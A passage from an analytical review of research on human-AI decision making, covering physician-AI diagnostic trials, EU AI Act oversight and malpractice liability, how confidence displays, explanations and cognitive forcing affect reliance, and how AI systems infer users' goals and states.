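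The AI also made some answers worse. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, despite instructions to disregard them. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases where it had seen them, and in 3% of those where it answered first. An AI that repeats a physician's ideas produces fewer useful disagreements, which lowers the benchmark.

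None of the trials found synergy. In the last two, the difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone was not significant, but this doesn't show that they were equal. In the 2025 trial, the physicians' true average could have been from 9 points below the AI's to 7 points above it. On augmentation, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 find that clinicians with language models do better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis, but that results vary widely between studies and the risk of bias is substantial.

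### If the AI is better alone, why keep the person?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that there will soon be no good reason to pair physicians with AI in some kinds of medical work. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, they write that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also surpasses the two together, so a physician who checks its work would tend to make care worse. They limit the claim to mental tasks such as taking a patient's history, diagnosing and choosing tests.

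*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. It also cites a randomised trial in which patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which the essay also cites, adding a person improved results when people outperformed the AI and worsened them when the AI outperformed people. Two of the essay's co-authors have commercial interests in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a health-care AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

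The AI's lead alone does not establish their conclusion. In the fracture example, the AI is 10 points better than the radiologist, yet an ideal user of both would beat the AI by 8 points. The meta-analyses show that people seldom use AI that well. The argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a person can correct only the errors the AI still makes. If an AI is right in 98% of cases and a physician would be right in half of the rest, the physician can add at most one percentage point. Wrongly overturning 2% of the AI's correct answers would more than cancel that gain. Chess had reached this stage by 2017, when programs alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and programs.

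Sumant Ranji, a physician who replied to the essay, doubts that the tests measure what matters to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. This result is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but it doesn't favour physicians over AI, because the trial tested clinicians who used AI, and most evidence for clinicians using AI also comes from written cases.

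A common reason for keeping a person involved is that AI can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used sepsis detection program that missed 67% of patients with the condition when outside researchers tested it, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Accuracy in the developer's own tests doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. But a doctor at the bedside may not notice when the program fails to raise an alert. Staff who regularly compare its alerts with later diagnoses are more likely to discover such a failure, and they can do this without approving every decision.

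Checking each case can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, when the AI's errors are especially harmful. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A supervisor catches 5 of them but also overturns 20 right answers, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%. The supervision does more good than harm only if the errors it prevents are, on average, more than four times as harmful as those it introduces. That might be true if the AI's errors are missed heart attacks and the supervisor's are unnecessary blood tests. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so an evaluator making this argument has to record how serious each one is.

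People may also know things that the AI does not. A physician can notice that a patient is frightened or in more pain than they admit. In the trials, the AI worked from summaries that clinicians had written, and Goh and colleagues warn against taking its high score as a reason to let it diagnose without a physician's oversight. People's extra knowledge is a strong argument for keeping them involved, but a weaker one for giving them the final say, since they could pass on what they know and let the AI decide. The argument is most convincing when the information is hard to put into words or arrives too late to enter. Testing it requires comparing physicians and AI on real patients, with the AI limited to the information it would have in practice.

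Another option is to divide the cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its assessments did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. The assessments helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, with help from AI only when they are unsure. This fits the finding that divided labour is associated with greater synergy. However, the proposal depends on the AI's confidence being well founded, and nobody would check the cases in which its confidence was high but its reading was wrong.

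Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that having a physician approve every case will lower accuracy when the task is narrow, all the relevant information is on the screen, and the AI is far more accurate. Many critical decisions do not meet these conditions. A commander or a grid operator has to weigh conflicting aims, and there may be no agreed answer for judging whether the AI is better. Patients may also want a physician. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he doubted anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Such a preference is a legitimate reason to keep physicians in charge, whether or not they improve the diagnosis.

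### Oversight law and liability

In many settings, the law currently determines whether an AI can work without a person. The medical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules assume a human supervisor, and that there is no payment category for care without a clinician.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Oversight must take place while the system is in use and aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The person responsible must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer must work out suitable measures, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These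 duties do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The power to override a system does not by itself make anyone safer, as the earlier example of staff who overruled a ward alarm showed. Langer and colleagues say that effective overseers need access to the relevant information, control over the system and the right intentions for the role. They suggest measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures part of this, but an evaluator should also count the right outputs that people overturn.

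Liability rules may discourage the overrides that oversight depends on. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports experiments in which mock juries considered malpractice cases against a radiologist. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist had missed a lung cancer that the AI had found. In both experiments, jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had also missed the problem.

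The experiments do not show that doctors risk losing a lawsuit for correctly overruling an AI, because the radiologist was wrong in both scenarios and real juries may behave differently. But a doctor who is about to overrule an AI doesn't know whether it is right. Dismissing a correct warning could lead to a lawsuit, while acting on a false one usually leads to another scan. It is therefore safer for the doctor to follow the AI's warnings more often than is best for patients, which is overreliance by the decision-theoretic definition. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, expects some doctors to order unnecessary tests for this reason.

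The American Medical Association wants new laws that protect clinicians when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure might help in court as well as in the clinic, because fewer of the mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

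## What people understand about the AI, and what helps them judge its advice

A jury may treat a doctor more fairly if it knows how often an AI is wrong. But the doctor has to accept or reject the advice before anyone knows whether it is right, and so needs a way to tell whether the AI is likely to be wrong about this particular patient. That judgement depends partly on the doctor's mental model, a working idea of how the AI behaves, and partly on what the screen shows next to the advice.

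### What a good mental model contains

A good mental model lets a user interpret and predict a system and know its limits, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI. Knowing the limits matters most for judging advice, because someone who knows only what an AI does well has no reason to reject anything it recommends.

People can have ideas about how a system behaves or about how it works inside. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers look for both, and also for analogies and ideas that treat the AI as a person. Knowing how the AI behaves is often enough to judge its advice. For example, a radiologist may know nothing about neural networks but know that the one they use misreads scans of patients with metal implants.

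Not every weakness is worth learning. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to pick out the kinds of case that people should know about:

coverage = the AI's errors on this kind of case / all its errors

error ratio = the AI's errors on this kind of case / its right answers on this kind of case

In the example of Ana and Ben, the AI was right about 95 of 100 routine scans and 65 of 100 scans of rare conditions. Rare conditions account for 35 of its 40 errors, a coverage of 88%, and it made 35 errors to 65 right answers on them, an error ratio of 0.54. Ana therefore has valuable knowledge when she expects more errors on them. A warning about "difficult cases" might have even higher coverage, but it would include too many right answers for anyone to act on it.

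Stringham and colleagues set the cutoff at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They applied it to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each requires. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the cutoff, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old now, but the comparison suggests that as AI improves, fewer of its errors may fall into patterns that a person could learn. A hospital could lower the cutoff, but this would produce more warnings about correct advice. Users also have to learn a new set of weaknesses whenever the model changes.

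### How researchers test mental models

Researchers have many ways to find out what people believe about an AI. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, lists interviews, thinking aloud during a task, drawing, card sorting, comprehension scales, prediction tests and teach-back, in which people explain the system as if teaching someone else. Each method is based on a different idea of what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare.

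Open methods, such as interviews and teach-backs, can uncover mistakes that the researcher never thought to ask about. The workshop proposal mentions a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list, and who may therefore send confidential data to another company. The programmer might reveal this belief when using an open method, but a prediction test would detect it only if it included a question about those files.

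Prediction tests are better for measuring how much people know, because each prediction is right or wrong. People predict either what the AI will answer or whether its answer will be right. A nurse may be able to do the first but not the second, for example by foreseeing that an alarm will stay silent without knowing whether it should. Predicting whether the answer will be right is the relevant test for judging advice. One way to score it is with the prediction score introduced earlier, which is the share of errors people foresaw minus the share of right answers they doubted.

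Stringham and colleagues used the second version to re-examine a result from Mozannar and colleagues, who had taught people where an AI tends to fail. The lessons made people more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them, but not when a language model helped them with exam questions. In their own user study, Stringham and colleagues asked participants to predict whether the language model would succeed or fail. The teaching improved these predictions, although it had not improved the accuracy of person and AI together.

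These results are compatible because someone who correctly expects the AI to fail at a maths problem still has to solve it, like Avery and Blake with their images. Recognising a likely error is much more useful when people can act on it, such as by calling a colleague or ordering another test, which they can't do in an experiment with exam questions. Evaluators should therefore measure both how well people predict the AI's errors and how accurate their final answers are. If people predict errors well but still answer poorly, this suggests that they need an alternative to the AI more than further lessons about it.

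The lessons may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues found that the earlier team's automatic method for discovering weaknesses did not accurately recover known ones, whereas prompting a language model to describe the failures came close. Good descriptions can improve decisions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) covers spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds, and reports that telling people how the AI behaved on particular kinds of case could significantly raise the accuracy of person and AI together.

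### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand the AI. Four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a rating. It measures how well people feel they understand the AI, and a fluent explanation can produce that feeling by itself. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease diagnosis in which non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. People in that position would probably report that they understood the AI quite well.

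People misjudge even their own performance, which they can observe more easily than the workings of an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) followed participants who had misjudged how well they did on a first batch of tasks and then received a tutorial. Those who had overestimated themselves improved somewhat in accuracy, RAIR and RSR, while those who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse. Overall, participants showed no significant change, so correcting people's opinion of themselves does not reliably improve their decisions either.

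### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

Makers of AI systems often state a single accuracy figure. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this figure with information about the individual case. They recruited 272 Americans online, about 50 for each of five groups. For each case, participants read a description of a Californian, including age, type of job, education and weekly hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 (80%).

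The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong, so that they could show the AI's record on similar cases. The tree grouped people by characteristics associated with errors, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. The tree's accuracy was a modest 66%.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
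| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy and the record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the overall 80% figure had about 32% higher odds of following right advice and 33% higher odds of following wrong advice, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The overall figure does not help people tell right advice from wrong because it is the same for every case. Seeing the AI's record on similar cases more than doubled the odds of following right advice and did not significantly change how often people followed wrong advice.

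The study provides weaker evidence that the record is better than the overall figure. Those two groups differed by 1.9 percentage points. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Both case-by-case displays could also mislead people. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the confidence and the record were both low for four and both high for the other four. When these values were low, showing the confidence cut the odds of following the wrong advice by 39%, and showing the record cut them by 45%. When the values were high, showing the confidence nearly tripled the odds, and showing the record nearly doubled them.

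Some of the same researchers later presented the study to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). The article describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The study's results do not support this. In those cases, people who saw the record followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference was not significant.

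Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions". The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, even though their scores did. *Beyond Confidence Scores* takes this to suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. But every group that had the AI saw the same number of cases and learned the answer after each, so exposure cannot explain why their scores differed. The displays are the more likely cause. People may have used them without learning anything about the AI, or they may have learned something that the ratings did not capture, as Behzad and colleagues suspect. A prediction test at the end, with the displays switched off, could have shown which of these happened.

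### Stated confidence

An AI's confidence can help people judge its answers only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. Calibration does not guarantee this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are right. AUROC2 measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

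Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) call an AI well calibrated if it scores well on AUROC2 in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*. In each of 100 trials, participants drove two simulated robots through a narrow doorway by remote control and judged which one responded with less delay. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw an AI's choice and confidence rating, and could then change their minds. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from the 80 who passed checks on accuracy and attention.

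The AI was a stand-in that was right 70% of the time for every participant. Its confidence ratings came from people who had done the task earlier. For 42 participants, those people tended to be more confident when they were right (AUROC2 of at least 0.65). For the other 38, they were people whose confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right (AUROC2 of 0.55 or less).

With the better ratings, 42.5% of the changes people made corrected an error and 11.0% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, a ratio of nearly four to one. With the worse ratings, the figures were 28.4% and 25.6%, so people gained almost nothing by changing their minds. Each pair of percentages should add up to 100, because there were only two robots to choose from, but they add up to about 54. The paper may be counting changes in confidence as well, but the ratio of corrections to new errors is still informative.

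The researchers also tested a rule that adopts whichever answer came with more confidence, the person's or the AI's, instead of letting the person decide. Under this rule, accuracy was 75.0% with the well-calibrated AI and 70.5% with the other AI. The task adjusted its difficulty to keep people at about 70% accuracy, so combining their answers with the second AI's barely improved on either alone.

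Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a poorly calibrated AI hurts performance. They paired the AI with participants' previously recorded answers and compared the rule with the better member of each pair. They report that the rule did significantly worse, but their test statistic (t = −1.15) is much too close to zero to be significant. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that two equally accurate AIs can differ greatly in how much they help, solely because of their confidence ratings. This is still important for anyone buying such a system.

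An AI's unreliable confidence might still be useful in training people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people's own calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 between the first and third phases when they saw the AI's original confidence, but did not fall when they saw recalibrated confidence. The error is the average squared gap between how sure people were and how often they were right, so the typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The display that teaches people to judge their own certainty may therefore differ from the one that helps them with the current case.

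### Explanations

Feature-based explanations mark the facts or parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. They help if the person knows enough about the subject to notice that the AI relied on something irrelevant, such as a ruler next to a mole. Example-based explanations show similar cases with known answers, so the person can check whether the resemblance is real. In the experiment on explanation styles described earlier, examples improved RAIR but worsened RSR.

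An AI usually explains why its answer is right, even when the answer is wrong, so its explanation gives only one side. The citations that persuaded dermatology physicians were one-sided in the same way. Raees and Papangelis also point out that a careful reader may reject a correct answer if the explanation is wrong.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In the skin disease study, non-experts became more accurate with AI, mostly because they deferred to it. Wrong advice did not mislead the primary care clinicians, and they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. A designer who tested explanations only on the public would see accuracy rise and might add them to a product for doctors, who did better without them.

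### Why two reviews disagree about explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis found larger augmentation in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This result (p = 0.002) would remain significant after correcting for two dozen tests, so it is firmer than their finding about divided labour. Yet Raees and Papangelis, also in 2026, list feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance. The 2024 meta-analysis is closer to their view. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a commentary for designers, quotes its conclusion that explanations and confidence scores "do not impact the effectiveness of human-AI collaboration".

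Much of the disagreement comes from the outcomes measured. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about 70 of them. Someone who follows the AI half the time, at random, gets 50 right, 35 by following the AI and 15 by rejecting its answer. If an explanation leads them to follow it 70% of the time, still at random, they get 49 + 9 = 58 right, but their discrimination score is still zero. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the general point that following an AI more often can raise accuracy without any better ability to recognise its errors.

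If explanations worked mainly in this way, they would increase augmentation more than synergy. The 2026 meta-analysis found a link with augmentation only, which is consistent with this. But few of its experiments measured synergy, so it could have missed a real effect on synergy.

The AI systems and tasks also differ. Vaccaro and colleagues included only generative AI, which can set out an argument in sentences. A doctor who reads that two drugs interact may recall the fact and find the right answer, even if the AI's conclusion is wrong. Highlighted words or similar pictures offer less help of this kind. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the advice typically came from a classifier, and nearly all participants were lay people or crowdworkers, who mostly chose their answers from a short list. Most participants also had to answer before they saw the advice, so these experiments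 provide little evidence about explanations shown from the start.

Neither review is conclusive. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, so the AIs that explained themselves may also have been better or had more skilled users. The "no effect" conclusion is based on three experiments for example-based explanations, two for feature-based ones and one for displays of uncertainty. Raees and Papangelis list deductive arguments, another kind of explanation, among the aids that helped.

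Feedback may explain some of the variation within each body of research. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that, in the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants learned whether their answers were right and with negative synergy when they did not. This is probably because people who see outcomes can learn which explanations to trust. If so, an explanation that works in a laboratory with instant feedback may fail in a clinic where a diagnosis takes weeks to confirm.

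On this evidence, explanations probably help people benefit more from a good AI, partly by persuading them to use it and partly by giving them information. The evidence that common kinds of explanation help people catch the AI's mistakes is much weaker. A trial could test for both effects by comparing the same AI with and without explanations, running it alone on the same cases, and reporting RAIR and RSR alongside accuracy.

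### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing the software so that people have to think before or while they see the advice. The software may ask for their own answer first, make them wait, or give only part of an explanation for them to complete. The idea is that people often accept wrong advice because they never examine it, so a better explanation would make no difference.

Raees and Papangelis rate cognitive forcing as helpful, citing a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They also list second opinions as helpful. The brain-teaser experiment described earlier supports this, but only for accurate advice.

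The drawbacks of such designs are less well documented than the benefits. Of the 22 experiments in the review, five measured mental demand and four asked about people's preferences. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers who introduce such designs barely measure how people engage with them. A tired doctor can type any first answer to reach the advice, and the log will not show whether they thought about it.

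The most obvious drawback of asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is the extra time it takes. In the workflow studies mentioned earlier, people were faster when the AI went first. Suppose that asking for a first answer adds 30 seconds to each of 100 cases and prevents two errors. That is 50 minutes of extra work, or 25 minutes for each error prevented. The time is well spent if the errors are missed cancers, but an engineer facing twenty alarms in a storm cannot spare the 30 seconds.

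Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what a right answer is worth to them. People are less likely to overrely on an AI when a mistake could embarrass them in front of their boss than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people need to be forced to check the advice in a critical decision, and how much they would resent it.

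Forcing people to think about the AI's advice probably helps some much more than others. Extra thought can solve a brain teaser, but it doesn't teach a non-expert dermatology. The clinicians in the skin disease study resisted wrong advice without this help. Forcing most helps people who know enough to find the AI's error but would not otherwise have looked for it, such as a competent doctor at the end of a long shift.

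A designer could limit the delay by asking people for a first answer only when the AI's record on similar cases is poor. Most decisions would then be as fast as before. But this would give no protection when the AI is wrong despite a good record. Half of the AI's errors in the income experiment were of this kind, and they were the cases in which people most needed a reason to stop and think.

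## What the AI understands about the people it supports

A prompt to stop and think may help a tired doctor but waste a rested doctor's time. To treat the two doctors differently, software needs information about the doctor as well as the patient. *Building empathy into human-machine interaction* (Shafti and Lim, 2023), an article for Cambridge Consultants, describes a machine with one model of its task and another of the person it works with.

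### Goals, knowledge, states and ways of deciding

A system could model four things about a person, each of which calls for different data.

| What the system models | Typical data | How it makes the inference | What it could do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Commands, options opened or rejected, answers to questions | Compares the person's actions with what people pursuing each goal tend to do | List the options that serve the goal first |
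| Knowledge | Test answers, past errors, documents opened | Estimates which facts or skills the person lacks | Explain only what is unfamiliar |
| Momentary state (workload, stress, attention) | Skin conductance, brain activity, gaze, mouse movements | Applies a classifier trained on people who reported their state or did tasks of known difficulty | Delay or shorten a message, or point out a missed event |
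| Way of deciding | Past decisions, personality questionnaires | Learns what the person tends to choose in which situation | Predict the person's choice, or pick a kind of support that suits them |

Some things about a person change faster than others. An estimate of their expertise may stay accurate for months, but a stress reading from ten minutes ago may be useless.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, by Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, describes Cognitive Shadow, a system that learns from experts' decisions to predict how they would rate a threat at sea. A second model estimates how likely each prediction is to be right, so that the system can act alone when this estimate is high. The researchers tested the system in simulated surveillance of Canadian Arctic waters. A model that learns from experts copies their mistakes as well as their skill.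 If they habitually underrate the threat from small boats, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will too, so an evaluator should compare its ratings with the true threat as well as with the experts' ratings.

### Inferring a goal from actions

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Bayesian models among the established ways for a computer to infer what someone believes or wants. Such a model starts with a probability for each possible goal. When the person does something, it multiplies each probability by how likely that action would be if the person had that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

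Take the earlier example of the engineer with an overloaded power line and a storm on the way. Suppose that on past shifts engineers wanted the cheapest solution 80% of the time and the most spare capacity 20% of the time. The engineer now opens the storm forecast. Engineers who want spare capacity do this 60% of the time, and those who want to save money do it 20% of the time. The probability that this engineer wants spare capacity rises from 20% to 43%:

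(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%

Next, the engineer rejects the cheapest option. Engineers who want spare capacity do this 70% of the time, and those who want to save money do it 10% of the time:

(0.43 × 0.7) / (0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 0.1) = 84%

After two actions, the assistant has good reason to list the options with the most spare capacity first. It should still show the others, because there is a 16% chance that the engineer wants the cheapest one.

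The inputs to this calculation can be wrong. A cautious engineer may check the forecast and reject the cheapest option every night, whatever the goal, so percentages based on other engineers would mislead the assistant. The true goal may also be missing from the list. If the engineer is preparing to take a line out of service for repairs, the probabilities of the two listed goals still add up to 100%, and the assistant grows confident in a wrong answer.

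The assistant can also distort its own evidence. If it shows only cheap options, the engineer has to pick a cheap one, and the assistant infers that the engineer wants to save money. An evaluator can check for this by testing the inference on sessions where the assistant changed nothing on the screen.

An assistant can also choose some of its replies to draw out what the user prefers, as does the software described in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026). In the control room, an assistant might learn more from one direct question about cost and spare capacity than from watching the operator for ten minutes.

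### Signals from the body and behaviour in context

Cambridge Consultants had a Human-Machine Understanding group by 2021, when it published *Unlocking Human-Machine Understanding with emotion monitoring*. Its emphasis has since shifted towards behaviour in context. *Actionable insight* (2026), ITEC's summary of a conference talk by the company's Bill Hodson, calls this approach "more robust and practical than chasing fragile physiological signals" and says that a prototype predicted people's goals from their actions without invasive sensors. These are the company's claims about its own product, and the summary gives no accuracy figures or comparison with sensors.

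Independent evidence supports part of the claim. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, explains that the same physiological reading may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. Adding more sensors doesn't necessarily help, because several readings can change together for the same irrelevant reason. Facial expressions are ambiguous too, since a frown can mean concentration or anger. The preamble to the EU's AI Act questions the scientific basis of emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may express the same emotion in different ways.

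Workload is also hard to estimate outside simple laboratory tasks. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review, describes a study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but measures of their brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance together explained only 2.2% of the variation in the workload they felt.

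*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that did somewhat better in a desk-based setting. The system used skin conductance, mouse movements and the known difficulty of each question to judge whether people needed help with a general-knowledge quiz. Its judgements matched people's own reports 61% of the time. But judging from the published rates of offers and missed requests, people wanted help with roughly 55% of the questions, so a system that always offered help would have been right almost as often.

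Physiological signals can, however, show fatigue that performance does not. Vogl cites a simulated flight in which the body showed signs of fatigue while performance stayed fairly stable. Cambridge Consultants' claim is therefore most plausible for goals, which a pulse cannot reveal, and least plausible for fatigue that has not yet affected behaviour.

### How well language models infer what people think

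A language model works mainly from behaviour in context, because it has the conversation and often a record of what the person has done. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier on how often chatbots check that they have understood. The experiment used 300 conversations in which one person was teaching, emotionally supporting or trying to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote the next message in their place. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. Tests on other models suggested that training on people's preferences between answers made models do these things less often.

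*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. It reports that the chatbots clarified in 2% of turns and their users in 6%. But this compares assistants with users, and in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. The better evidence of a problem is that users had to correct or reword what they had said in about 23% of their turns with a chatbot, compared with 7% with a human assistant, although the tasks were not identical.

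The same paper tested whether models ask a question when a request calls for one. Models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost never asked a question when one was needed, although they were nearly perfect on requests that didn't need one. A small model reached 54% when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and told it to ask. Much of the failure therefore came from default behaviour that instructions could change.

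Newer models are better at working out what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task in a behaviour-based test, while later ones matched people at modelling what others know and believe. Testing behaviour matters because a model can answer questions about someone's beliefs without being able to predict what they will do. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which leading models scored above 95% on inferring mental states but below 50% on predicting behaviour.

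These tests use situations with known answers. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what real collaborators were thinking, using a map task with 25 pairs of people. The guide had a map with a route on it, and the follower had to draw the route on a map without one, using only typed messages from the guide. Afterwards, both people went through their own actions and labelled how clear the team's goal had seemed at each one, whether they had thought their partner understood, and why they had acted as they did. The dataset, ALMANAC, contains 2,987 labelled actions.

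The researchers then asked six language models to predict the labels. The table gives results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet in pairs where the guide could watch the follower draw. The last column shows how often the most common label occurred in the test sessions, for guides and followers combined.

| What the model predicted | Followers | Guides | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the team's goal was | 75% | 48% | 57% |
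| Whether the partner had understood | 76% | 51% | 71% |
| The person's reason for the action | 56% | 27% | 47% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models infer shared matters, such as the team's goal, better than private reasoning. Part of that difference comes from the test, which offered six possible reasons for an action but only four descriptions of the goal. Judging by the last column, someone who always chose the most common label would have come close to the model's score on whether the partner had understood, and might well have beaten it for guides. The models also received the person's labels for earlier actions, which a working assistant would not have. Training on the dataset helped, at least with followers, for whom a much smaller model reached 81%, 84% and 65%.

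Guides planned the route in their heads and only typed messages, so their actions revealed less. Many critical decisions also leave an assistant little behaviour to interpret. For example, a commander may study a map for ten minutes and then give one order.

### When the AI asks before it answers

Assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions, which gives them better information about what people want and also affects how people treat the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, such as by proposing a two-week installation.

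| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted more of the AI's answers, both correct and flawed. The gap between their acceptance of correct and flawed answers was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for people who had not answered questions, so they were no worse at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted their preferences better.

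But people accepted the flawed answer more often when the flaw was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about (60% of the time, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere). If an assistant has asked a doctor how a patient feels about surgery, the doctor may then check what it says about surgery less carefully. To address this, a designer could have the assistant check its answer against each stated requirement and display the result.

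### Whether adapting to people improves their decisions

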